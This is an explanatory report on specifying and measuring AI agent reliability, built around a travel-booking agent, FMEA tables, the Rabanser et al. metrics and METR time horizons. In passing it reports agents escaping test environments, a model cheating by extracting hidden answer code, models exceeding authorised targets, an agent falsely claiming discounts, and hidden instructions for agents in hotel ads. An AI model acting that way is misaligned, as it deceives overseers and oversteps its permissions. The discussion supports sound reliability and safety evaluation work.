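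4. **Network and governance.** Several agents, or the people responsible for them, fail as a group. One agent may summarise the customer's request for another and leave out her nationality, which decides whether she needs a visa.

The second and third levels are easy to confuse. If the agent ignores its rule to stop after two attempts at payment, its loop has failed. If it then charges a card that the customer never authorised, its conduct has also failed. One incident can involve all four levels, as Pan and colleagues show with cybersecurity tests in which AI agents escaped their test environments. An agent found an open network path (component), continued past the intended boundary (loop) and affected real systems without permission (conduct), and the testers' oversight was too weak (governance).

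Classifying a failure by level can be contentious because the level affects who has to make the repair. Pan and colleagues treat the Air Canada chatbot's advice on bereavement fares as primarily a component failure. They say the same of a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained nonexistent references and an invented court quotation. A model produced false text in both cases, but someone at Deloitte also delivered the report without catching the quotation, and better models alone would not fix that. A company that classifies such cases as component failures may keep replacing models when it needs a reviewer.

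The fourth level also affects how reliability is calculated. Suppose the booking agent gets one ticket in 100 wrong, and the company adds a second agent to check each purchase. If the checker misses one error in 100, independently of the first agent, only one wrong ticket in 10,000 gets through. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so the two error rates can't be multiplied this way. If the checker shares the first agent's blind spots and misses half of its errors, one ticket in 200 is still wrong, which is half the original error rate rather than a hundredth of it.

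### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) turns such a list into a plan of work. The US military introduced it in the 1940s, and manufacturers still use it widely. A team writes down how each step of a design could fail, why, what would happen next, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit the harm.

In the classical version, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the team works on the highest numbers first. Three rows for the travel agent, with invented scores, might look like this:

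| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Effect | Warning sign | Control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys the same ticket twice | Component and loop | Payment page stalls, and the agent retries without checking whether the first payment went through | Customer pays $600 too much until she gets a refund | Two charges for one passenger and flight | Check the booking status before any retry | 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 |
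| Agent claims a discount for which the customer does not qualify | Conduct | Agent has a price limit and is free to tick eligibility boxes | Airline charges the full fare or refuses boarding | Passenger type differs from the profile | Fill in eligibility only from the profile | 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 |
| Agent books a route that needs a transit visa | Network | Planning agent's summary omits the customer's nationality | Airline turns the customer away at check-in | Required field is missing from the summary | Pass the original request along with the summary | 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 |

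The false discount ranks highest, mainly because it is so hard to detect. Customers complain about double charges, but hardly anyone complains about a ticket that was cheaper than expected, so a team that ranked failures by number of complaints would have put the false discount last.

Multiplying the scores can also mislead. Suppose the agent keeps buying tickets until somebody intervenes. This would be extremely severe, very rare and easy to notice, so it might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, a third of the score for an ordinary double purchase. The scores are ranks, and a severity of 10 is more than twice as bad as a severity of 5. In 2019, the car industry's joint American and German handbook replaced the product with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. Pan and colleagues' summary of FMEA for AI lists twelve failure modes with their levels, causes, warning signs and controls,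 but gives no numerical scores.

A small number of severity classes avoids the false precision. The travel company could use four:

- **Minor:** the customer loses some time or less than $50, for example through a wrong seat.
- **Moderate:** she loses up to $1,000, as with a duplicate ticket.
- **Severe:** she loses more than $1,000, is stranded abroad, or has her passport or card details exposed.
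- **Critical:** one event costs more than $10,000 or harms many customers at once.

Financial loss is useful for ranking failures by severity, but it doesn't cover every case. An exposed passport number has no market price, so someone has to classify the exposure as a severe failure and record why.

### Grading the agent by its consequences

Severity classes rank individual failures, but the company also has to decide how much caution the agent needs as a whole. The US bank regulator, the OCC, has a useful framework for this, which it announced on 4 November in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework does not cover the travel company, which is not a bank, but payments by an AI agent raise much the same problems in either business.

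The OCC suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. It would classify risk by those consequences, by how far the system acts in place of a person (the transfer of agency), and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication is not a criterion, so the OCC warns about even simple agents if they can start transactions. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives a longer list of factors, including whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data are, and how many permissions the agent has.

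Using these factors, the travel company could place three versions of its agent in different tiers even if all three used the same model. A version that drafts itineraries for employees, who then make the bookings, would need the least control. A version that fills the basket and waits for the customer to press "pay" would need more, since she may not notice a wrong date. The version in the example, which pays while she sleeps, would need the most, because nobody approves the purchase and some of the tickets are non-refundable.

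Morrison Foerster distinguishes two forms of oversight. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an action before it happens. With a human "on the loop", a person monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The practical ability is harder to provide. An employee who watches fourteen bookings an hour has about four minutes for each one, but the agent may pay within seconds of choosing a flight. Unless the system delays the payment, she can arrange refunds but can prevent very little. The company should not treat oversight that comes too late as a reason to move the agent to a lower tier.

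A reliability requirement should arguably also account for an agent's sophistication, because more sophisticated agents can have more failure modes. A fare calculator can claim a false student discount only if a programmer has written that option, whereas a capable model may find routes to its goal that nobody listed. The OCC's approach addresses sophistication only indirectly, through autonomy and the range of permissions. Consequences are still the better starting point, because a company can establish how much an agent is able to spend much more easily than it can predict what methods it might find.

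Banks do not have to adopt any of this. As Morrison Foerster points out, the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. The tiers also do not set a limit on how often an agent may fail.

### Stating the operating envelope

For the booking agent, the operating envelope might cover requests written in English by adults who want economy flights on twenty listed airlines, on routes that need no transit visa. Each request would be for at most four passengers and cost at most $1,500. Pan and colleagues would add assumptions about the tools, such as the version of each airline's booking interface.

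The envelope should also include problems that will arise in real bookings, such as stalled payment pages, redesigned airline forms and hotel advertisements with hidden instructions for AI agents.

The company also has to say what the agent should do outside the envelope. When a customer asks for a route that requires a transit visa, the agent should stop before it pays and hand the request back. Booking the trip anyway should count as a failure, even if the ticket turns out to be right. Otherwise the company could excuse any failure by declaring afterwards that the trip was outside the envelope. Enforcing these limits on a running agent is part of deployment.

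### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with automatic protection against hazards, does attach numbers to its tiers. The international standard IEC 61508 applies to electrical and electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions that are needed at most once a year and another for functions in frequent or continuous use:

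| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure each time | Function in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

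Engineers derive the required level from the hazard. Suppose the reactor would exceed its safe pressure once in ten years without protection, and the operator can tolerate an accident once in 5,000 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2. As in the OCC's approach, the requirement depends on the consequences of failure and not on how sophisticated the equipment is, but here it is a figure that somebody can check.

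The figures do not transfer directly to the booking agent. One failure in 1,000 looks like SIL 2 on the first scale. A valve with that failure rate, needed once a year, would fail about once in 1,000 years, but an agent with the same rate and 10,000 bookings a month would fail ten times a month. That is about 0.014 failures an hour, some 1,400 times the upper limit for SIL 1. This compares only the numbers, since a wrong ticket is not a dangerous failure in the sense of the standard. A SIL also applies to one protective function, not a whole product, so the agent as a whole could not be "SIL 2", though a device that blocks excessive payments might be.

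IEC 61508 treats software differently from hardware. Engineers can estimate how quickly a valve will wear out, but a programming fault is present from the first day and appears whenever the right conditions arise. For software, the standard therefore prescribes development and testing methods, which get stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Neither approach fits an agent built on a language model well. The agent does not wear out, but its output varies by chance, and engineers cannot find its faults by reading the code line by line.

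### From a tolerated loss to a failure rate

The travel company can still borrow the reasoning, starting from the harm it will tolerate and working back to a rate. Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk: the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. If N is the number of bookings a month, s the average loss per wrong booking and L the tolerated monthly loss, the highest acceptable failure rate is

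p = L / (N × s).

The company makes 10,000 bookings a month. Suppose that a wrong booking costs $200 on average, since customers can change some tickets for a small fee and lose the full price of others, and that the company will tolerate $2,000 of losses a month. Then

p = 2,000 / (10,000 × 200) = 0.001,

or one wrong booking in 1,000. This allows ten wrong bookings a month, and the expected loss is 20 cents per booking.

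The result depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. If it counted only its own $20 liability per wrong ticket, the formula would give one in 100. The requirement should therefore state that s includes customers' losses.

"Tolerate" is ambiguous as well. If the company means $2,000 a month on average, one in 1,000 is the right limit. If it means that losses should rarely exceed $2,000, that limit is too loose. If failures are independent and the agent exactly meets the target, it would still make more than ten wrong bookings in about 42% of months by chance. To stay at ten or fewer in roughly 96% of months, the company would need a rate of about six in 10,000.

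This calculation misses some failures. The false student discount saved the customer $50, so it would count as a gain, at least until an airline noticed. The company therefore needs a separate limit on how often the agent uses forbidden methods, regardless of cost. It might allow one in 10,000 bookings.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

Very different patterns of loss can also have the same average. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 wrong bookings cost $100 each. In the remaining case, a payment page stalls and an agent with no limit on retries buys the same $600 ticket 167 extra times on a corporate customer's account, which costs $100,200. The average is still almost exactly $200 per wrong booking, and an agent that gets one booking in 1,000 wrong still meets its target.

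With ten wrong bookings a month, such a runaway purchase would happen about once in 100 months, or a little over eight years. In a typical month the company would lose about $1,000, half of what it tolerates. It would have an 89% chance of getting through any given year without a runaway purchase, and the average loss in its records for such a year would be $100 per wrong booking. If it put this figure into the formula, it could relax its limit to one wrong booking in 500, but this would also double the frequency of runaway purchases if they remained the same share of all failures.

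Pan and colleagues say that agents commonly follow this pattern, in which most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Under the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, a bank's monitoring may address rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The practical answer for the travel company is to set a separate limit for each severity class. It could keep the limit of one in 1,000 for wrong bookings overall, allow a severe failure at most once in 50,000 bookings, or about once in five months, and treat critical failures differently.

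Suppose the company will accept one runaway purchase in 1,000 years. If it relied on the agent alone, the agent could make this mistake only once in 120 million bookings, and no affordable test before launch could demonstrate that. The company could instead put a spending cap in the payment service, where the agent cannot change it, and calculate how reliable the cap must be, as the reactor's engineers do. The agent attempts a runaway purchase about once in eight years, so the cap can fail up to once in every 120 times it is needed. This requirement is much easier to meet, provided that whatever misleads the agent does not also disable the cap.

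The eight years are a guess, because the company has not run the agent for nearly that long. If the agent attempts such purchases ten times as often, the cap must fail no more than once in 1,200 attempts. That is still a modest requirement for ordinary software that compares a running total with a fixed limit.

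## Measuring how reliably an agent behaves

The travel company has set a limit of one wrong booking in 1,000 and now has to find out whether its agent stays within it. It can run the agent on a set of test bookings and report the share it gets right. Most published scores for AI agents are averages of this kind, but an average doesn't show whether the agent would get the same booking right tomorrow, whether it can cope when a website malfunctions, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, or how much damage its mistakes do.

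### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the test bookings. The first fails every booking for a trip with several stops, which make up 10% of the test, and completes all the others. The second has a 10% chance of failing any booking, however simple.

Researchers write pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. With eight attempts, the patchy agent scores

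pass^8 = 0.9 × 1^8 + 0.1 × 0^8 = 0.90,

while the erratic agent scores

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43.

The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it reverses the two agents' ranking. With eight attempts, the patchy agent still scores 0.90, but the erratic one scores almost exactly 1, because its chance of failing eight times in a row is one in 100 million. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run eight attempts against automatic tests and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit the travel company, which can't buy eight tickets and keep only the best.

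Since pass^8 concerns repeats of one task, it says little about a customer who books eight different trips. If her trips resemble a random draw from the test set, she has a 43% chance of avoiding a failure with either agent. The difference matters to someone who flies the same simple route every week, and it matters even more to the company. It can exclude trips with several stops from the patchy agent's operating envelope and sell the rest with confidence, but no such boundary would help with the erratic agent. (The erratic agent has one advantage. Where a failure is obvious and harmless, such as a search that returns no flights, a second attempt usually works.)

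A related measure, outcome consistency, separates repeatability from success. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task, then

outcome consistency = the mean of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks.

A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes half the time contributes 0. The patchy agent therefore scores 1, and the erratic agent scores (1.8 − 1)^2 = 0.64. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

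### Consistency and robustness

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures for agents, including outcome consistency. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The version for the ICML machine-learning conference corrects an error in how an early preprint calculated outcome consistency, so older quotations of that score may be wrong.

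Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result. Suppose the booking agent searches for fares, reads the customer's profile, pays and sends a confirmation in one run, but reads the profile before searching in the next. It took the same four kinds of action equally often, so its distributional consistency is 1. To measure sequence consistency, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from 1. Here, two changes in four actions give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Variation in order makes an agent harder to audit, even when it books every ticket correctly.

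The last part of consistency is resource use. An agent might handle the same request with 3 tool calls one day and 47 the next, which makes costs hard to budget. For each resource, the measure divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. It then averages these ratios and converts the average x into a score of e^(−x). If the average ratio is 0.5, the score is about 0.61.

The three robustness measures all have the same form:

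robustness = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1.

Fault robustness measures how well an agent handles tool failures, such as a request that times out. Environment robustness covers harmless format changes, such as an airline's system returning dates as "Jan 15" instead of "01-15". Prompt robustness covers different wordings of the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that understands "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a customer writes "Friday AM". If the booking agent's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% when customers rephrase their requests, its prompt robustness is 0.90 (81/90).

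A ratio avoids marking a weak agent down twice for the same weakness, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent with 40% accuracy in both conditions. A perfect score also covers only the faults in the test. If the test includes timed-out searches but not stalled payments, an agent can recover from every timeout, get a perfect score, and still buy a second ticket when a payment stalls.

### Predictability

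Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence helps people decide which results to check. Testers ask the agent to rate its confidence in each result from 0 to 1, then compare these ratings with the actual outcomes.

Calibration is the match between confidence and success. (Lee and See apply the same word to people's trust.) When the agent reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Testers sort the results into groups, or bins, by confidence and compute

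calibration = 1 − the sum over bins of (share of results in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|.

Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent with good discrimination knows its weak spots, even if its percentages are too high or too low across the board. The Brier score takes account of both qualities. With c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), it is

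Brier score = 1 − the mean of (c − y)^2.

This reverses the usual convention, in which a lower Brier score is better. The table compares two ways an agent that gets 90% of its bookings right might report its confidence. The second column of confidence levels comes from an illustration by Rabanser and colleagues, and the rest follows from the formulas, with a tie in discrimination counted as half.

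| | Reports 90% for every booking | Reports 95% for right bookings and 30% for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which bookings to check. With the second, the company could send every booking below 50% confidence to an employee, who would see all the wrong bookings and none of the right ones. Real agents fall between the two, but the example shows why knowing that an agent is "well calibrated" isn't enough to judge how useful its confidence is.

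These measures are also only as good as the confidence reports. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing the task. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objects that the wording of the question can change such ratings. For the booking agent, a warning after payment would also come too late to prevent the purchase. The company would need to ask for the rating before the agent pays, and test the ratings it gives at that point.

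### Safety, and why it stays out of the overall score

"Safety" has a narrow meaning in this scheme: how often an agent breaks set rules, and how badly. The rules might forbid it to reveal other customers' data or to change a booking without confirmation. A language model reads the record of each run and flags violations. Compliance is the share of tasks without any. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the tasks that do have violations, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Together they give

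safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score),

which is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. If 2% of bookings involve a violation and the average severity is 0.5, compliance is 0.98, the harm score is 0.5, and safety is 0.99.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety made up a quarter of the total, an agent that began committing a high-severity violation in one of every hundred tasks would lose only 0.0025 points overall, which no buyer would notice. They treat safety as a hard constraint instead, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

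The safety score still has the same problem, though. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with high-severity violations in 1%. The heaviest weight is only four times the lightest, whereas the travel company's severity classes run from losses under $50 to losses over $10,000. The company would do better to look at the number of violations in each class than at the combined score. The PREreview critic also points out that nobody has fully established how reliably the judging model rates harm.

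### What happened when fifteen models took the tests

Rabanser and colleagues applied the scheme to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks at three levels of difficulty, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes, so it resembles the travel company's business. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified, because the other 24 contained errors.

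Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models' "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. The researchers acknowledge that this setting may overstate the agents' reliability, since an agent tuned for the highest accuracy may need a temperature above zero. They also had another model write five paraphrases of each task, changed the names and formats in the tools, and injected faults with a probability of 0.2.

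Over these two years accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate measures moved very differently:

- **Calibration** improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well.
- **Compliance** also improved. The newest models broke the rules on τ-bench much less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.
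- **Discrimination** generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones.
- **Robustness** to faults and changes of format was already close to the maximum for most models. Sensitivity to paraphrases varied much more between models.
- **Consistency** barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so on every run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely.

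Two of these results matter most for the travel company. Wrong charges would cost its customers money, so the fall in violations is less reassuring than it sounds. Customers also phrase the same request in different ways, so a test with one wording per task would probably overstate how well the agent will perform in use.

The flat trend in consistency calls for caution because outcome consistency is symmetrical around a 50% success rate. If an agent's chance of success at every task rose from 10% to 50%, its consistency score would fall from 0.64 to 0, then return to 0.64 only at 90%. Some weak agents look consistent because they keep failing. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Larger models may also vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

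However, the measure's symmetry can't explain the whole problem. Princeton's *Key Findings*, the research team's online summary, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Such a gap exists only if an agent passes a task on some runs and fails it on others. The evidence that agents remain inconsistent is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have made no progress. A company comparing two agents should ask for pass^k as well as outcome consistency.

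The two benchmarks, each run with a single set of supporting software, cover a small part of what agents do. The newest models in the experiment, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are also no longer the latest, and some results on later models bear on compliance. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. OpenAI's announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the commercial product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

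That is a large improvement on one kind of violation. The travel company still can't tell from it whether GPT-6 Astra would book the same trip correctly five times in a row, and a model that stays within its authorised target may still charge the wrong amount.

### METR's time horizons

The time horizon is a common measure of how reliability changes with task length, which neither GAIA nor τ-bench shows directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent would succeed with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which may be only minutes.

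To estimate the horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. In the version that METR (2026) described in March, there were about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours long. Each model typically attempts every task eight times, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate.

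METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A program can check the answers to these tasks, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

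Individual horizons are also quite uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Some of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable.

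How evaluators treat cheating also affects the measured reliability. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and counted successes that broke the rules of the task. The travel company likewise had to decide how to count the false student discount.

### From a 50% horizon to 99%

A travel company has no use for an agent that succeeds half the time. To get from a 50% horizon to a stricter one, somebody has to assume how success falls with the length of the task. The simplest assumption, which the philosopher Toby Ord once favoured, is a constant hazard rate: in every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

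p = 2^(−t/h), so t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

With h = 27 hours, an agent would succeed at least 90% of the time on tasks of up to 27 × 0.152 ≈ 4.1 hours, and at least 99% of the time on tasks of up to 27 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.39 hours, or roughly 23 minutes.

The assumption has some appeal. A long task consists of many steps, any of which can ruin the result, so twice as many steps should mean twice as many chances to fail. It also fits METR's data reasonably well. But Ord gave it up in February 2026. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the deciding evidence is another researcher's analysis of METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive. For a given 50% horizon, it can be written as

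p = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail in any given minute the longer it has gone without failing. The estimate of k was significantly below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The table applies both curves to a 27-hour horizon, assuming k is still 0.6 for the latest models.

| Success rate | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
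|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

METR's own 80% horizons are also evidence against a constant hazard, under which the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard predicts 44 minutes at 80%, and k = 0.6 predicts 21. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so a constant hazard predicts nearly four hours at 80%, but METR's fit implies little more than one.

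This comparison is less decisive because the 80% figures also depend on the choice of curve. When METR tried other reasonable fits for recent models, the 50% horizon fell by up to 35% and the 80% horizon rose by up to 100%. If a single fit produced both of these maximum changes for Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon would be about 7.8 hours and its 80% horizon a little over two hours, compared with the 2.5 hours that a constant hazard would predict for the 80% horizon.

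*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. This is inconsistent with a constant hazard, under which an agent that succeeds at 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed at only about 21% of 30-minute tasks, because they contain 15 times as many minutes in which to fail.

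So the constant-hazard model probably doesn't describe METR's results correctly. It is less clear whether the risk falls while an agent works, because the analysis compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow the agent through one task. Suppose each task had its own constant hazard, high for some and low for others. The pooled results would still show k below 1, because the agent would tend to fail early on high-hazard tasks, and most long successes would come from low-hazard ones. The agents would then be like the booking agent, reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, and their risk of failure wouldn't fall during a task.

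At the high success rates a booking agent needs, the choice of curve matters more than the headline horizon. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but in Ord's example the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long, and Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's curve also predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, although models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR tried an alternative that caps success at 99.5% for any task, which fit about as well and would leave an agent with no 99.9% horizon.

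Suppose a booking would take a person 20 minutes. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies about 85 failures in 10,000 bookings, and k = 0.6 implies about 480. The travel company's limit is ten. These estimates aren't forecasts, because METR's tasks are mostly software and a travel site presents different difficulties. But a model that can handle half of all tasks that take an expert more than three working days can still exceed the company's limit on a 20-minute task, so the company has to measure the agent's failure rate on bookings directly.

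Agents may be less reliable in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons the two companies observed. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of AI capability instead of METR's direct measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But even an error of several times would leave a substantial difference.

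### Whether better models will make the measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. They accept that a perfect agent would make separate measures unnecessary, since an agent that succeeds every time is also consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence.

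The objection has more force for consistency than they allow, because it applies even to agents that aren't perfect. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. At 99% it must be at least 0.96, and at 99.9% at least 0.996. A company whose agent really succeeded in 99.9% of cases would learn little from its consistency score, but would still want to know whether its ten monthly failures shared a cause.

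Better results on a fixed benchmark are much weaker evidence of robustness. An agent could pass every test as originally worded and then fail when customers phrase their requests differently. An agent can also succeed at a task without following the rules, as GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden source code shows. A more capable agent may be better at following rules, but it also has more ways to get around them.

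How soon the objection will apply to the booking agent depends on the shape of the failure curve. With a constant hazard, 99.9% success at a 20-minute task would require a 50% horizon of about 230 hours, roughly three doublings from 27 hours. Horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data, according to Newsroom America, and at that pace three doublings would take about a year. With k = 0.6, the agent would need a horizon of about 18,000 hours. This would take more than nine doublings, or about three years, if the pace continued and k stayed the same. Ord reports that k has changed little as models have improved.

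Present models don't yet make the question urgent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two of the strongest public ones, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee.

### When consistency is unwelcome

More consistency isn't always better. Someone who repeatedly asks for honeymoon ideas won't want the same suggestions every time, and an agent that can try several routes to a goal may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. During training, emphasizing repeatability could make a model less likely to find better methods. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and allow users of the scheme to change the weights or leave out a dimension that conflicts with their purpose.

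Much of the objection concerns the steps an agent takes rather than whether it succeeds. If two customers make the same request and the agent books different flights, both within the budget and on time, both bookings count as successes and outcome consistency doesn't suffer. The travel company could therefore welcome variety while the agent searches and makes suggestions, but require a fixed sequence from entering passport details through payment, and apply sequence consistency only to those later steps.

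A company that chooses its own weights could raise its agent's overall score without changing the agent. If the agent does badly on paraphrases, for example, the company could decide that prompt robustness doesn't matter for its product. The PREreview critic objects that the scheme offers no principled guidance on weights and suggests basing them on factors such as whether actions are reversible and whether a person oversees them. The travel company should choose its measures, weights and failure limits at the design stage and publish the separate scores.

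An agent that always fails on the same trips is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, provided that the company knows which trips those are. If nobody has noticed the failures, consistency does harm because it makes them harder to detect. An agent that always chooses the airport ninety minutes out of town has an outcome consistency of 1, and a customer who repeats her request to check the result will get the same wrong airport.

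## How much a test result proves

Five hundred test bookings are too few to show that the travel company's agent meets the company's limit of one wrong booking in 1,000, even if the agent makes no mistakes. An agent exactly at that limit would have a 61% chance of getting all 500 right, and an agent that fails twice as often would still have a 37% chance.

### How many test bookings are enough

With independent failures, the chance of n clean bookings in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The company should choose n so that an agent at the limit, with p = 0.001, would rarely get through by luck. Statisticians often take "rarely" to mean at most 5% of the time, which gives

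(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

The company therefore needs about 3,000 bookings without a failure, as many as it handles in roughly nine days. The shortcut n ≈ 3/p works for any low failure rate p, because ln(1 − p) is then almost exactly −p and ln(0.05) is close to −3.

A company whose agent passes this test can claim "95% confidence" that the agent is within the limit. This means that an agent over the limit would pass less than one time in 20. The probability that this particular agent is within the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the company knew about the agent before the test.

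One failure doesn't have to end the matter, if the company has planned a longer test. It then has to keep the combined chance of no failures or one failure below 5%:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

With p = 0.001, this takes about 4,740 bookings. Longer tests cost more, but they are also fairer to good agents:

| Failures allowed | Test bookings needed | Chance of passing for an agent that fails once in 2,000 | Chance of passing for an agent that fails once in 5,000 |
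|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 75% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 39% | 87% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

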